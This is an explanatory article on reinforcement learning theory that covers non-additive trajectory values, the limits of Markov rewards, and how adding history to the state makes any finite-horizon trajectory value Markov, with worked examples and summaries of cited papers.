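# State augmentation and non-additive values over trajectories

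## What is a non-additive value over a trajectory?

In reinforcement learning and decision theory, a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run of a process, and a trajectory value is a number assigned to that sequence. The value is additive if it equals a sum of rewards for the individual steps. It is non-additive if no such sum exists, which can happen when the worth of a late event depends on a much earlier one. State augmentation, which adds information about the past to the state, is the usual way to make methods designed for additive values work on non-additive ones.

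### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning studies how an agent can learn to act well from experience. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, sets out the usual model. At each discrete time step, the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. One step later, the environment is in a new state and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. In one of the chapter's examples, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery level, high or low. It can search, wait or go back to recharge, and it earns one point for each can and loses three if the battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, either an action or a probability for each action.

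An environment is a Markov decision process if the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this Markov property as a restriction on the state, which must include everything about the past that matters for the future. The property describes how the environment behaves and doesn't restrict what a decision maker values. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) studies decision makers whose preferences depend on the entire realized history even though the physical state is Markov, for instance because past consumption has formed a habit.

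The agent tries to maximize its expected return. In the simplest case, the return is the sum of the rewards. Often a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, so that the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, this sum is finite even if the process never ends. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. Because returns are sums, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Almost all reinforcement learning algorithms estimate value functions, and many use this recursion to do so. The recursion relies on the rewards being Markov, which means they depend only on the current state, the action and the next state, not on how the agent reached the current state.

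A preference over states ranks single situations, such as a full battery above a flat one. A preference over trajectories ranks whole runs, and it may rank one run above another that contains the same situations in a different order. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that any reward function and discount factor together yield a preference over trajectories, which ranks them by return. Whether a given preference can be expressed as a reward is a harder question. Sutton's reward hypothesis, the optimistic answer, holds that maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Some recent work doesn't assume this. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) allows a human's score for a trajectory to be any function of the whole sequence. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms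 in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers.

When chance affects which trajectory occurs, preferences must also cover lotteries over trajectories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) and *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2024) both start from such preferences and apply the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If the preferences are complete and transitive and obey two conditions on how lotteries mix (independence and continuity), then there is a trajectory value whose expectation ranks the lotteries correctly, and it is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. These four axioms don't settle whether that value can be split into values for individual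 steps.

### A life of three days

Suppose a life has three days, each good (1) or bad (0), so 001 means two bad days followed by a good one. The value U of the life is the number of good days, plus 1 if the last day is better than the first.

| Life | Good days | Bonus | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
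| 110 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

No per-step reward reproduces this value. Suppose the state is the quality of the current day, and the actions are the same in all the lives under comparison. The reward may depend on the day number and on any two adjacent days, as a Markov reward can. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the qualities of the three days, the total for a life always has the form f(x₁, x₂) + g(x₂, x₃), because f and g can include rewards for single days and any discount factor that is constant or varies only with the day number.

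No choice of f and g works even if the totals only have to put the eight lives in the right order, ties included, rather than match the numbers in the table. Lives 001 and 101 tie at 2. Their totals are f(0,0) + g(0,1) and f(1,0) + g(0,1), so f(0,0) = f(1,0). The totals of 000 and 100 are f(0,0) + g(0,0) and f(1,0) + g(0,0), so they must also be equal. But 100 has value 1 and 000 has value 0, so 100 should rank higher. Since the argument uses only the order, no order-preserving rescaling of U would help.

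This requires a life of at least three days. In a two-day life, a single transition covers both days, so the reward for that transition can include the bonus. For the same reason, a Markov reward can include a bonus for every day that improves on the day before, however long the life is. The problem arises when the bonus depends on a relation between days that are not adjacent.

Rewards for pairs of adjacent days can fit the example if the discount factor varies with what happens at each step, as Bowling and colleagues allow. The move from day 1 to day 2 has a reward of 1 for each of those days that is good. The move to day 3 has a reward of 2 if day 3 is good, and the discount halves that reward if day 1 was good. This produces all eight values correctly. But the discount has to carry information about day 1 through to day 3, so the scheme amounts to a form of memory.

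### A test for interaction between steps

The proof generalizes to a test for any trajectory value. Pick two trajectories that pass through the same state at the same step, and exchange everything that comes after it. If the value is a sum of Markov rewards, the exchange only moves rewards from one trajectory to the other, and the combined total stays the same. Lives 000 and 101 share a bad middle day, and exchanging their last days produces 001 and 100. An additive value would therefore have to satisfy

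U(000) + U(101) = U(001) + U(100).

The left side is 0 + 2 = 2 and the right side is 2 + 1 = 3. The gap of 1 measures the interaction between the first and third days. A good third day adds 2 to the life's value if the first day was bad, but only 1 if the first day was good.

For three days, passing the test is also enough. If the sums agree for a bad middle day and for a good one, then

U(x₁, x₂, x₃) = U(x₁, x₂, 0) + [U(0, x₂, x₃) − U(0, x₂, 0)],

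where the first term depends only on days 1 and 2 and the bracket only on days 2 and 3. Those are the two rewards.

The test can be read as a choice between two gambles, each decided by a fair coin. The first coin gives 000 or 101, and the second gives 001 or 100. With either coin, days 1 and 3 are each good with probability one half, and day 2 is certainly bad. The coins differ only in which first days go with which last days, so a person with an additive value must be indifferent between them. A person with value U prefers the second coin, because its expected value is 1.5 and the first coin's is 1.

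Bowling and colleagues use gambles of this kind because an even chance of two outcomes lets them state that two differences in value are equal without assigning numbers. They use these gambles to define an extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference. In its undiscounted form, the axiom requires a person facing two equally likely histories not to care which one gets an extra step at the start. They proved that a preference satisfies this axiom and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms exactly when a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary by step, represents it.

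A value can fail the test even if its ranking of sure outcomes is additive. Suppose the value of a life is the square root of its number of good days. Counting good days ranks lives the same way, but the two sums in the test are about 1.41 and 2, because the square root makes the person averse to risk in the total number of good days. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved more generally that no increasing transformation of a return is itself the return of a Markov reward, apart from a change of zero and unit. In the three-day example, even the ranking of sure outcomes rules out a sum.

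### Time preference is not interaction

A wish for things to go better towards the end can be additive. A person who counts the last day double has the value x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃, and ranks 001 above 100, by 2 to 1, as U does. But the test sums agree, since 0 + 3 = 2 + 1. Weights that depend only on the day number express a fixed time preference, and every fixed time preference is additive. In ordinary discounting the weights shrink over time, but they can also grow. The textbook *Dynamic Programming* (2024) works through problems with a discount factor above 1, and notes that researchers commonly infer such preferences when people face unpleasant tasks and want to get them over with.

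The running example contains a time preference and something else besides. With days scored 0 or 1, the bonus equals x₃ − x₁x₃, so

U = x₁ + x₂ + 2x₃ − x₁x₃.

The first three terms give the value for someone who counts the last day double. The product x₁x₃ is an interaction that no choice of daily weights can reproduce. It arises because a life gains a bonus for ending better than it began but loses nothing for ending worse. If ending better added 1 and ending worse subtracted 1, the adjustment would be x₃ − x₁ and the total would be x₂ + 2x₃, which is additive. So a preference for improving sequences is weak evidence of non-additivity. A more informative experiment would change one day and check whether another day's contribution to the total changes too.

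### What a Markov reward cannot express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds of task that a designer might want to convey to a learning agent through a Markov reward alone, in a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions and a given discount factor. The first is a set of acceptable policies, all of which the reward should make optimal while making every other policy suboptimal. The second is a partial ordering of policies, which their expected returns from the start state should match. The third is a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length, which their returns should match. The paper proves that, for each kind, some environments have a task that no Markov reward can express.

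A single small example serves for all of them. The agent acts in state s₀ and then in state s₁, and in each it can choose action a or action b. The task is to use each action exactly once, so *ab* and *ba* are good and *aa* and *bb* are bad. With R for the reward, the returns are:

- *ab*: R(s₀,a) + γR(s₁,b)
- *ba*: R(s₀,b) + γR(s₁,a)
- *aa*: R(s₀,a) + γR(s₁,a)
- *bb*: R(s₀,b) + γR(s₁,b)

The two good returns add up to the same total as the two bad ones, so, as in the exchange test, the good trajectories cannot both have higher returns than the bad ones. For policies, if *ab* and *ba* are both optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so *aa* and *bb* are optimal too. Abel and colleagues showed that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities does not remove the problem.

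Some of their other counterexamples have little to do with interaction between steps. In one, the acceptable policy and an unacceptable one differ only in what they do in a state that the agent never reaches, so the two have equal returns under any reward. Bowling and colleagues take such cases as a sign that rankings of policies are an awkward starting point, and they begin from histories instead. That objection doesn't apply to the two-action example, because its good and bad trajectories differ in what happens.

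Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies, 200 for each setting, in small environments that mostly had four states and three actions. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express was below one in nearly all settings, and it fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. These results show that inexpressible tasks are not isolated oddities, but they don't measure how common such tasks are in practice, because random sets poorly represent what designers want. For a particular task, a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether suitable rewards exist, and find them if they do. This works because every return is linear in the unknown rewards, so each requirement that one policy or trajectory have a higher return than another is a linear inequality.

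The 2021 theorem shows that some environments have an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, informally restate it as a claim about every finite environment, which is false. With one state and two actions, a designer can reward either action or both equally, and there are no other sets to express. The theorem also doesn't limit which single behavior a reward can bring about. Skalse and Abate note that some Markov reward makes any given policy optimal, so long as the policy is deterministic and picks its action from the current state alone. One such reward gives 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 otherwise. They still prefer to ask about whole orderings of policies, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the optimum, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training does produce.

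All of these impossibility results take the state as given. Abel and colleagues say so explicitly, and they ask whether the state would have to change if rewards could depend on history. The proof for the three-day life needs a third-day state that contains no information about the first day. If that state recorded how the first day went, a reward on the last day could include the bonus.

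## How does adding the history to the state make any trajectory value Markov?

Markov rewards fail on the three-day life because the third-day state contains nothing about the first day. The most thorough repair is to make the state at each step the whole history up to that step. A reward that depends only on the current state can then depend on anything that has happened. For a finite horizon, one reward at the last step is enough to reproduce any trajectory value exactly.

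### The construction

Take a process with horizon H, where sₜ is the state at step t and aₜ is the action. Let U be any function that gives a number U(τ) to each trajectory τ. Build a new process from the old one as follows:

1. The state at step t is the full-history state hₜ = (s₁, a₁, s₂, …, aₜ₋₁, sₜ).
2. The available actions stay the same.
3. After action aₜ, the process moves from hₜ to the longer history (hₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with the probability that the original process gives to sₜ₊₁. It can't move to any history that contradicts hₜ.
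4. The reward is zero at every step before the last. At the last step the agent receives U(τ), which is a function of the final full-history state and the final action.

Transitions and rewards now depend only on the current state and action, so the new process is a Markov decision process with a Markov reward.

To see that it poses the same problem as the original, take any policy π. In the new process, a policy chooses an action on the basis of hₜ, so it is simply a policy for the original process that may use the whole past. In both processes the probability of a trajectory is the same product,

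p(τ) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | h₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | h₂) × …,

continued to the last action. The return along τ is a row of zeros plus U(τ). The expected return is therefore the sum of p(τ)U(τ) over all trajectories, which is the expected value of U. Since this holds for every policy, the new reward ranks all policies exactly as U does.

The proof does not require the original transitions to be Markov. Colaço Carr and colleagues, for example, allow the next observation to depend on the entire past, as when a user's next message to a language model depends on the whole conversation. In that case, Step 3 uses those history-dependent probabilities, and the full-history state makes both the transitions and the reward Markov.

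Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022) used this construction in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* for values that depend on the share of time an agent spends in each state. Their proof doesn't rely on that property, so it works for any U. They computed optimal policies for small environments with ordinary dynamic programming, working backwards from the last step. However, the number of full-history states grows exponentially with the horizon.

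If the return is discounted, the last reward has weight γᴴ⁻¹, so the terminal reward should be U(τ)/γᴴ⁻¹ instead of U(τ). With three days and γ = 0.9, a life worth 2 should get a terminal reward of 2/0.81, or about 2.47. With a hundred steps and the same γ, the multiplier is about 34,000. If all trajectories have the same length, leaving out this correction doesn't change the ranking, because it shrinks every value by the same factor. If some runs end sooner than others, leaving it out favors good runs that end early. In that case, the exponent should be the number of steps before the run's last step, which the history records.

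### The three-day life with a choice

For the three-day life, the terminal reward is just the value U from the table of eight lives. Suppose day 1 is good or bad with equal probability, and that evening the person picks one of two plans. The indulgent plan makes day 2 good and day 3 bad. The patient plan makes day 2 bad and gives day 3 a three-in-four chance of being good. Working backwards from the terminal rewards gives the value of each plan:

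| Day 1 | Indulgent plan | Patient plan |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | U(010) = 1 | ¾ × U(001) + ¼ × U(000) = 1.5 |
| Good | U(110) = 2 | ¾ × U(101) + ¼ × U(100) = 1.75 |

The best policy is to be patient after a bad first day and indulgent after a good one, with an expected value of (1.5 + 2)/2 = 1.75. If each day had a fixed weight, the ranking of the plans wouldn't depend on day 1. The calculation also treats a bad second day after a bad first day (worth 1.5) and a bad second day after a good one (worth 1.75) as different states, although the original state doesn't distinguish them.

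### Other ways to divide the total

The proof depends only on the total reward along each trajectory, so any other rewards on histories with the same totals give every policy the same expected return. A general way to construct such rewards is to assign a score v to every history, complete or not, with v = 0 for the empty history and v = U(τ) for a complete trajectory. At each step the agent receives the change in score. These changes add up to U(τ) because the intermediate scores cancel. With discounting, the change at step t must be divided by γᵗ⁻¹.

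Three such divisions for the three-day life are:

| Life | All at the end | Bonus on day 3 | Bonus in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 0, 0, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 010 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, −1 |
| 101 | 0, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 |

In the last column, a bad first day brings the bonus immediately, and a bad third day cancels it. The daily numbers differ widely between columns, but each row's total is the same in every column.

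The change-in-score recipe can produce every division of a trajectory's value into step rewards, because for any rewards on histories one can define v as the running total. Divisions of the same total differ only in the scores they give to unfinished histories. A preference that satisfies the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms fixes the totals, up to the choice of zero and unit, but it doesn't fix the rewards for individual steps, which affects what those rewards can mean.

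Bowling and colleagues use the same construction but have less freedom in choosing the rewards. In their setting, preferences cover histories of every length, so an unfinished history already has a utility, and the reward for a step is the utility it adds. They call the resulting version of the reward hypothesis trivial, and note that computing such a reward can require a complete memory of the past.

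### Fixed states and free states

The claim that a preference has a Markov reward means different things depending on whether the states are fixed in advance. If they are, the claim can be false, as it is for the three-day life with one day's quality as the state. The exchange test from the previous section can show this from a person's choices between gambles.

If the states can be chosen freely, the statement is true of every preference that has a trajectory value with a finite horizon, so it rules none of them out. The exchange test shows why. The test takes two trajectories that share a state and exchanges their continuations from that state. When each state includes the full history, two trajectories share a state only if they were identical up to that point. Exchanging their continuations then turns each trajectory into the other, so the two sums in the test contain the same terms and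 must be equal.

On this reading, we learn nothing about what a person values from the fact that their reward is Markov in some state. Someone who counts good days, someone with value U, and someone who cares only whether the pattern of good and bad days is a palindrome all have such a reward. This also doesn't show that the person's values were additive all along, since every term in the sum can be zero except one that contains the whole original value.

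The same generality makes the construction a good method. Theorems about Markov decision processes don't depend on what the states represent, so they apply to any problem written in this form, whatever kind of value it involves. For example, *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process* (2026) extends a result for policies without memory to policies that use the past. It treats each pair of history and current state as a new state, which makes the process Markov, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. The new state space grows with time, so a practical implementation would replace the history with a learned summary.

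Results about optimal policies carry over to the new states, but hypotheses about human behavior may not. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) is about inferring people's attitudes to risk from their behavior. The paper considers adding past rewards to the state but rejects the idea, partly because a model of behavior designed for the original states may not be realistic for the new ones. For example, the hypothesis that people respond only to their present circumstances is testable, but it becomes impossible to disprove if "present circumstances" may include a person's entire past.

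The choice of states can also be restricted without being fixed. For instance, the claim that a preference has a Markov reward given one extra bit of memory excludes many preferences. The economist David Kreps studied such reduced memories under the name "summarized utility" in *Markov Decision Problems II*.

### Preferences that no trajectory value represents

The construction starts from a number U for each trajectory and reproduces its expectation, but some preferences over lotteries can't be represented by the expectation of any such number. Suppose someone must give a single prize to one of two equally deserving people and strictly prefers tossing a fair coin to choosing either person outright. Let *a* and *b* be the trajectories in which the first and the second person get the prize. For any U, the coin toss has the value ½U(*a*) + ½U(*b*), which can't be greater than both U(*a*) and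 U(*b*). Adding the history to the state doesn't help, because there is no suitable U to divide among the steps.

One reply is to record the toss as part of the trajectory. Receiving the prize after a fair toss is then a different outcome from receiving it by the giver's choice, and U can assign it a higher value. This is state augmentation again, and it has a similar drawback. If any apparent violation of the independence axiom can be redescribed as a preference for a richer outcome, the axiom no longer rules out any pattern of preferences.

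Goals that concern averages over many runs produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent makes two visits, each to place A or place B, and should split them evenly. If U scores each run separately, AB is perfect, AA and BB are worst, and a coin flip between AA and BB is just as bad. If the goal concerns the average distribution of visits instead, the coin flip is perfect, because on average half of the visits are to each place. Mutti and colleagues studied what is lost by optimizing the average distribution when the goal concerns a pooled sample of n runs. They proved that this loss shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n for goals that vary smoothly with the distribution. The loss can be large for a single run. In one of their tests, with three states and six steps, the agent that planned on full histories always spread its visits evenly, while the policy that was best for the average distribution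 chose at random and sometimes produced uneven runs.

Skalse and Abate discuss a goal that ranks policies by the lowest of several expected returns. If *a* earns only one kind of reward and *b* only another, each has a lowest return of zero, and choosing between them by coin flip does better than either. If the goal instead took the minimum within each trajectory and then averaged those minimums, it would be an ordinary trajectory value and the construction would apply.

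A penalty on variance fails in the opposite direction. If the value is the mean return minus three times its variance, a certain return of 0 scores 0 and a certain return of 1 scores 1, but a fair coin flip between them scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, less than either. Bowling and colleagues describe a case where an agent with such a penalty first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough, the agent should choose the opposite of what it received. They attribute the problem to their extra axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and propose augmenting the state. With memory, the agent can follow the best policy, and some reward on the augmented state makes that policy optimal. But no such reward reproduces the ranking of all policies, because a variance penalty also violates independence.

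An agent can sometimes plan optimally even if its preferences have no trajectory value. Colaço Carr and colleagues give two examples. In one, any chance of a catastrophe makes a lottery worse than every lottery without that risk. In the other, a second criterion matters only when two lotteries tie on the first. Neither preference has a trajectory value, since both violate continuity and the first also violates independence. Yet both have optimal policies in every finite environment with a finite horizon. The theorem that guarantees this requires complete and transitive preferences and a weaker form of independence: if B is at least as good as A, then after each is mixed with the same third lottery, B's mixture must still be at least as good as A's. An agent can then find an optimal policy by comparing actions at each history, from the last step backwards. The paper also gives a complete and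 transitive preference that has no optimal policy, so those two conditions alone aren't enough.

### Infinite horizons

A process that never ends has no last step at which to give the terminal reward, but rewarding each change in score may still work. After t steps, these rewards add up to the score of the history so far, so U is a sum of history-dependent rewards exactly when some score on finite histories converges to U(τ) along every infinite trajectory. A discounted sum of bounded daily qualities meets this condition because distant days can barely change it. So does the value "1 if there is ever a good day, otherwise 0", with a score that is 0 until the first good day and 1 from then on.

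The value "1 if good days occur infinitely often, otherwise 0" doesn't pass. Suppose, for contradiction, that some history-dependent rewards add up to this value along every infinite sequence of good and bad days. Build a sequence as follows:

1. Add bad days. If they continued forever, the value would be 0 and the running sum would approach 0, so after finitely many bad days the sum is below 1/3. Stop there.
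2. Add good days. If they continued forever, the value would be 1, so after finitely many good days the sum is above 2/3. Stop there.
3. Return to step 1 and repeat without end.

Every round contains at least one good day, because the sum has to rise from below 1/3 to above 2/3. The sequence therefore has infinitely many good days, and its value is 1. But its running sum keeps falling below 1/3 and rising above 2/3, so it doesn't converge, which contradicts the assumption. Discounting doesn't avoid the contradiction, because a history-dependent reward can already include any discount factor. Allowing unbounded rewards doesn't avoid it either, because the proof doesn't assume that rewards are bounded.

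This example is an ω-regular objective, a requirement on infinite sequences that a finite automaton can check. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) reports a growing trend towards using such objectives for tasks that never end. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that how often rewards arrive does not matter for these objectives. The goal in the example is met as long as good days keep occurring, even if they become so rare that their long-run frequency is zero.

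A sum of rewards can nevertheless lead an agent to the right behavior. In the scheme of *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020), translated to this example, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each good day, and after each good day the run ends with probability 1 − ζ. With ζ = 0.99, a policy that would produce good days forever has an expected total of 100. A policy that would produce exactly ten has an expected total of about 9.6, although its value under the original goal is 0. The expected totals don't match the original values, even after rescaling. But the paper proves that if ζ is close enough to 1, any policy that maximizes the expected total also maximizes the probability of satisfying the goal.

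For other infinite-horizon goals, the only obstacle is missing memory. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (2024) considers the goal of visiting a petrol station exactly once. It proves that for any reward defined on the given states, some policy that maximizes the long-run average reward fails to maximize the chance of success. If the reward may also depend on an internal memory state, every ω-regular objective has a reward that avoids this problem.

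Decision theorists studied arbitrary values of infinite sequences well before this literature. In *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I*, Kreps generalized the optimality equations of dynamic programming to any utility defined on the sequence of states, and analyzed utilities with suitable convergence properties. Bowling and colleagues instead start from preferences over finite histories and rank one policy above another if it does better at every history length beyond some point. Their framework does not cover goals that no finite history can settle, such as having infinitely many good days.

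### What the history leaves out

A full-history state includes only what the process records about the past. If the three-day record marks each day only as "good" or "bad", but the person also cares whether a good day was earned or lucky, two lives with the same record can have different values. Any reward computed from the record will be the same for both. A designer who knows the environment's probabilities can base the reward on the average value of all the lives that fit the record. This gives the correct expected value for every policy that relies on the record alone, but the reward has to change whenever those probabilities change.

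A more complete record won't always be enough, because some values depend on things that didn't happen. Skalse and Abate call a task modal if it evaluates an agent partly by what it could have done. Their example is the instruction to always be able to return to the starting state. Suppose a robot walks through the same three rooms in two buildings, and in one of them a door locks behind it. The sequences of rooms and actions are identical, but the robot satisfies the instruction only in the building where it can still go back. Within a single known building, the designer can work out which rooms allow a return and write the reward accordingly. If the same reward has to work in both buildings, the state must include facts about the doors, even if the robot never tries them.

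Bowling and colleagues allow the designer to observe more than the agent does and to supply rewards based on those observations. The reward can then be Markov in the designer's states even though the agent can't compute it. Mutti and colleagues consider a version of their construction in which the true state is the full history but the agent observes only its latest element. The reward is unchanged, but the best policy may require the agent to remember what it has seen.

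### From preferences over histories to a discounted sum

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough for a reward on histories. To reach a reward that depends only on the latest transition, Bowling and colleagues add temporal γ-indifference. Write *t·A* for the lottery that begins with transition *t* and continues with lottery A. In terms of the utility u, the axiom requires that for all lotteries A and B,

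u(*t·A*) − u(*t·B*) = γ(*t*) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(*t*) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the transition. Starting with *t* may shrink the difference between two continuations, but it must shrink all differences by the same factor. The axiom itself mentions no utilities. It requires indifference between two gambles. One gives *t·A* with probability 1/(1 + γ(*t*)) and otherwise B, and the other gives *t·B* with that probability and otherwise A.

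The discounted sum follows quickly. Let A be a history h and B the empty history, set the utility of the empty history to zero, and define the reward r(*t*) as the utility of *t* alone. The equation becomes

u(*t·h*) = r(*t*) + γ(*t*)u(h).

Applying it repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives r(*t*₁) + γ(*t*₁)r(*t*₂) + γ(*t*₁)γ(*t*₂)r(*t*₃), a discounted return in which the discount can vary from step to step. A constant discount factor requires γ(*t*) to be the same for every transition, and an undiscounted sum requires it to be 1.

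Bowling and colleagues also relate their axiom to the simpler memoryless axiom from earlier work by Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh. The memoryless axiom requires that a person who prefers continuation A to continuation B still prefers A when the same transition comes before both. If γ(*t*) may be any positive number, including numbers above 1, the two axioms are equivalent for anyone who satisfies the other four.

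Value U violates the memoryless axiom when each transition is a single day. After a bad first day, the person prefers "bad, then good" to "good, then bad", because 001 is worth 2 and 010 is worth 1. After a good first day, the person is indifferent, because 101 and 110 are both worth 2. The previous section's varying-discount scheme avoided this conflict because each transition covered two adjacent days. Two continuations could follow the same transition only if they had the same second day, so "bad, then good" and "good, then bad" were never compared.

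## How much of the past does a given value need?

A full-history state records everything that has happened, including many facts that don't affect the value. An agent can forget a fact if histories that differ only in that fact can share a state. Sometimes they can share one because their values are equal, and sometimes because the values differ only by a constant or a scale factor.

### When two histories can share a state

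If two histories, h and h′, have the same length and end in the same original state, an environment with Markov transitions behaves the same way after both. We write h·c for the trajectory that begins with h and continues with c.

In the simplest case, two histories h and h′ satisfy U(h·c) = U(h′·c) for every continuation c. The agent can then treat them as one state, and a terminal reward still reproduces U. Extending both histories by the same step preserves this equality, so the agent can compute its new state using only its old state and the latest step.

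Requiring two histories to have equal values before the agent can treat them as the same is stricter than necessary. Suppose each day of a life counts twice as much as the day before. No two lives then have the same value, so no two histories meet the requirement, and the agent would have to remember everything, even though this value is additive and the agent needs no memory.

The remedy is to merge histories h and h′ if their values differ by the same constant k under every continuation c, so that U(h·c) − U(h′·c) = k. The constant can't affect any later choice, and the agent can receive it before the histories merge. Suppose we fix one default continuation for each state and step, and let the score v(h) be the value of h followed by the default. As in the previous section, the reward for each step is the change in score. If h and h′ differ by k, their scores differ by k both before and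 after the same next step. The change in score is then the same for both histories, so the reward depends only on the merged state and the step taken from it.

This condition is the exchange test in another form. The difference is constant exactly when

U(h·c) + U(h′·c′) = U(h·c′) + U(h′·c)

for all continuations c and c′. A value is therefore additive on the original states exactly when all histories that reach the same state at the same step differ only by constants. That extends the three-day result to any finite horizon. If a value isn't additive, the histories that reach a state fall into several groups, and the number of groups measures how much memory the value needs there.

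### Values that differ by a scale factor

Suppose a bad first day halves the worth of every later good day. With n good days after the first, a life is worth 1 + n if the first day was good and n/2 if it was bad. The difference between the two depends on n, so the value isn't additive. But the first day never changes which continuation, or which gamble over continuations, is better, so an agent can ignore it when making later choices. The same is true for any two histories h and h′ if U(h·c) = k + m × U(h′·c) for every continuation c, where k and m are constants and m is positive.

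Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, worked out what kind of reward such preferences require. They added the memoryless axiom to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and proved that a preference satisfies all five exactly when its utility has the form

u(*t*·τ) = r(*t*) + m(*t*) × u(τ).

This is the previous section's recursion, with τ for the rest of the trajectory after transition *t*, except that the multiplier m(*t*) can be any positive number. They call a process with such returns an affine-reward Markov decision process. The proof starts from the axiom, by which preferences over continuations are the same whether or not *t* comes before them. Two utilities that represent the same preferences over lotteries can differ only in their zero and unit, so putting *t* first can only shift the utility by r(*t*) and rescale it by m(*t*). In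 the example, a bad first day has r = 0 and m = ½, and a good one has r = 1 and m = 1.

If all the expected values exist, some optimal policy uses only the current state, because past rewards add a constant to the value and past multipliers rescale it. But an ordinary sum of rewards also needs m = 1 everywhere, which the memoryless axiom doesn't guarantee. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's additivity axiom adds this requirement. Like the undiscounted form of temporal γ-indifference, it requires a person with an even chance of τ or nothing to be indifferent between putting *t* before τ and putting *t* before nothing. The expected utilities are ½[r(*t*) + m(*t*)u(τ)] and ½r(*t*) + ½u(τ), which are equal only if m(*t*) = 1 or τ is worth nothing.

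A designer who wants ordinary rewards can keep the product of past multipliers as a memory variable. If every multiplier is at most 1, the designer can instead end the run with probability 1 − m(*t*) after each transition, which multiplies later rewards by m(*t*) on average.

### The running example over 30 days

A 30-day version of the three-day life has a value equal to the number of good days, plus 1 if day 30 is better than day 1. Its history records only whether each day was good or bad. The states are counted separately for each day because the day number is part of the state.

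| What the state holds besides the day number | States on day 1 | States on day t, from day 2 on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 2 | 2ᵗ | 2,147,483,646 |
| The first day, the current day and the number of good days | 2 | 4(t − 1) | 1,742 |
| The first day and the current day | 2 | 4 | 118 |

The second row merges histories with equal values. For each of the four combinations of first and current day, the t − 2 days between them can include 0 to t − 2 good ones, which gives t − 1 possible counts. The agent needs the count because it receives the whole value at the end.

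In the third row, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each good day as it happens. Histories with the same first day then differ only by constants the agent has already received, so it doesn't need to remember how many good days it has had. It still needs to remember the first day, because that affects how much a good last day adds.

Both summaries keep a few distinctions on day 30 that the value no longer needs. Merging last-day states of equal value would reduce the larger summary from 1,742 states to 1,685, and giving the bonus on the transition into day 30 would reduce the smaller one from 118 to 116. These reductions matter less than the growth rates. Over 60 days, the totals would be about 2.3 quintillion states for full histories, 7,082 for the larger summary and 238 for the smaller one.

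### Deriving the smallest state from preferences

In the 30-day example, the formula for U shows what to remember. Haskell starts from preferences instead and derives the memory from them. The decision maker chooses how much to consume in each of finitely many periods, while a physical state, such as the condition of the economy, follows a finite Markov chain. Preferences rank pairs of a history and a plan, so it is possible to compare the same plan after a traumatic past and after a happy one. Haskell merges two histories if they satisfy three conditions:

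- They end in the same physical state.
- The decision maker is indifferent between them under every common plan.
- They remain equivalent after every common next step.

The last condition is needed because a plan covers several possible next states. Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely, and a boom is worth 1 more after h than after h′, while a slump is worth 1 less. Every plan has the same expected value after both histories, but once the boom or the slump arrives, the values after the two histories differ by 1. Comparing single continuations, as above, avoids this problem because each continuation specifies everything that happens.

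Haskell proves that the merged states support a step-by-step evaluation of plans, given six axioms:

- Preferences are complete and transitive.
- They are continuous.
- Today's preferences over tomorrow's options agree with tomorrow's.
- Last-period preferences match a given valuation of complete histories.
- More consumption today is strictly better if everything that follows is equally good.
- Today's consumption doesn't affect the ranking of risky futures.

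A further assumption guarantees, among other things, that every risky future has an equally good riskless one. The value of a plan then depends only on the merged state, current consumption and a risk-adjusted value of what follows. The merged state is also minimal, in that any other state that supports a recursive calculation of the same utilities must also distinguish any two histories that this one distinguishes.

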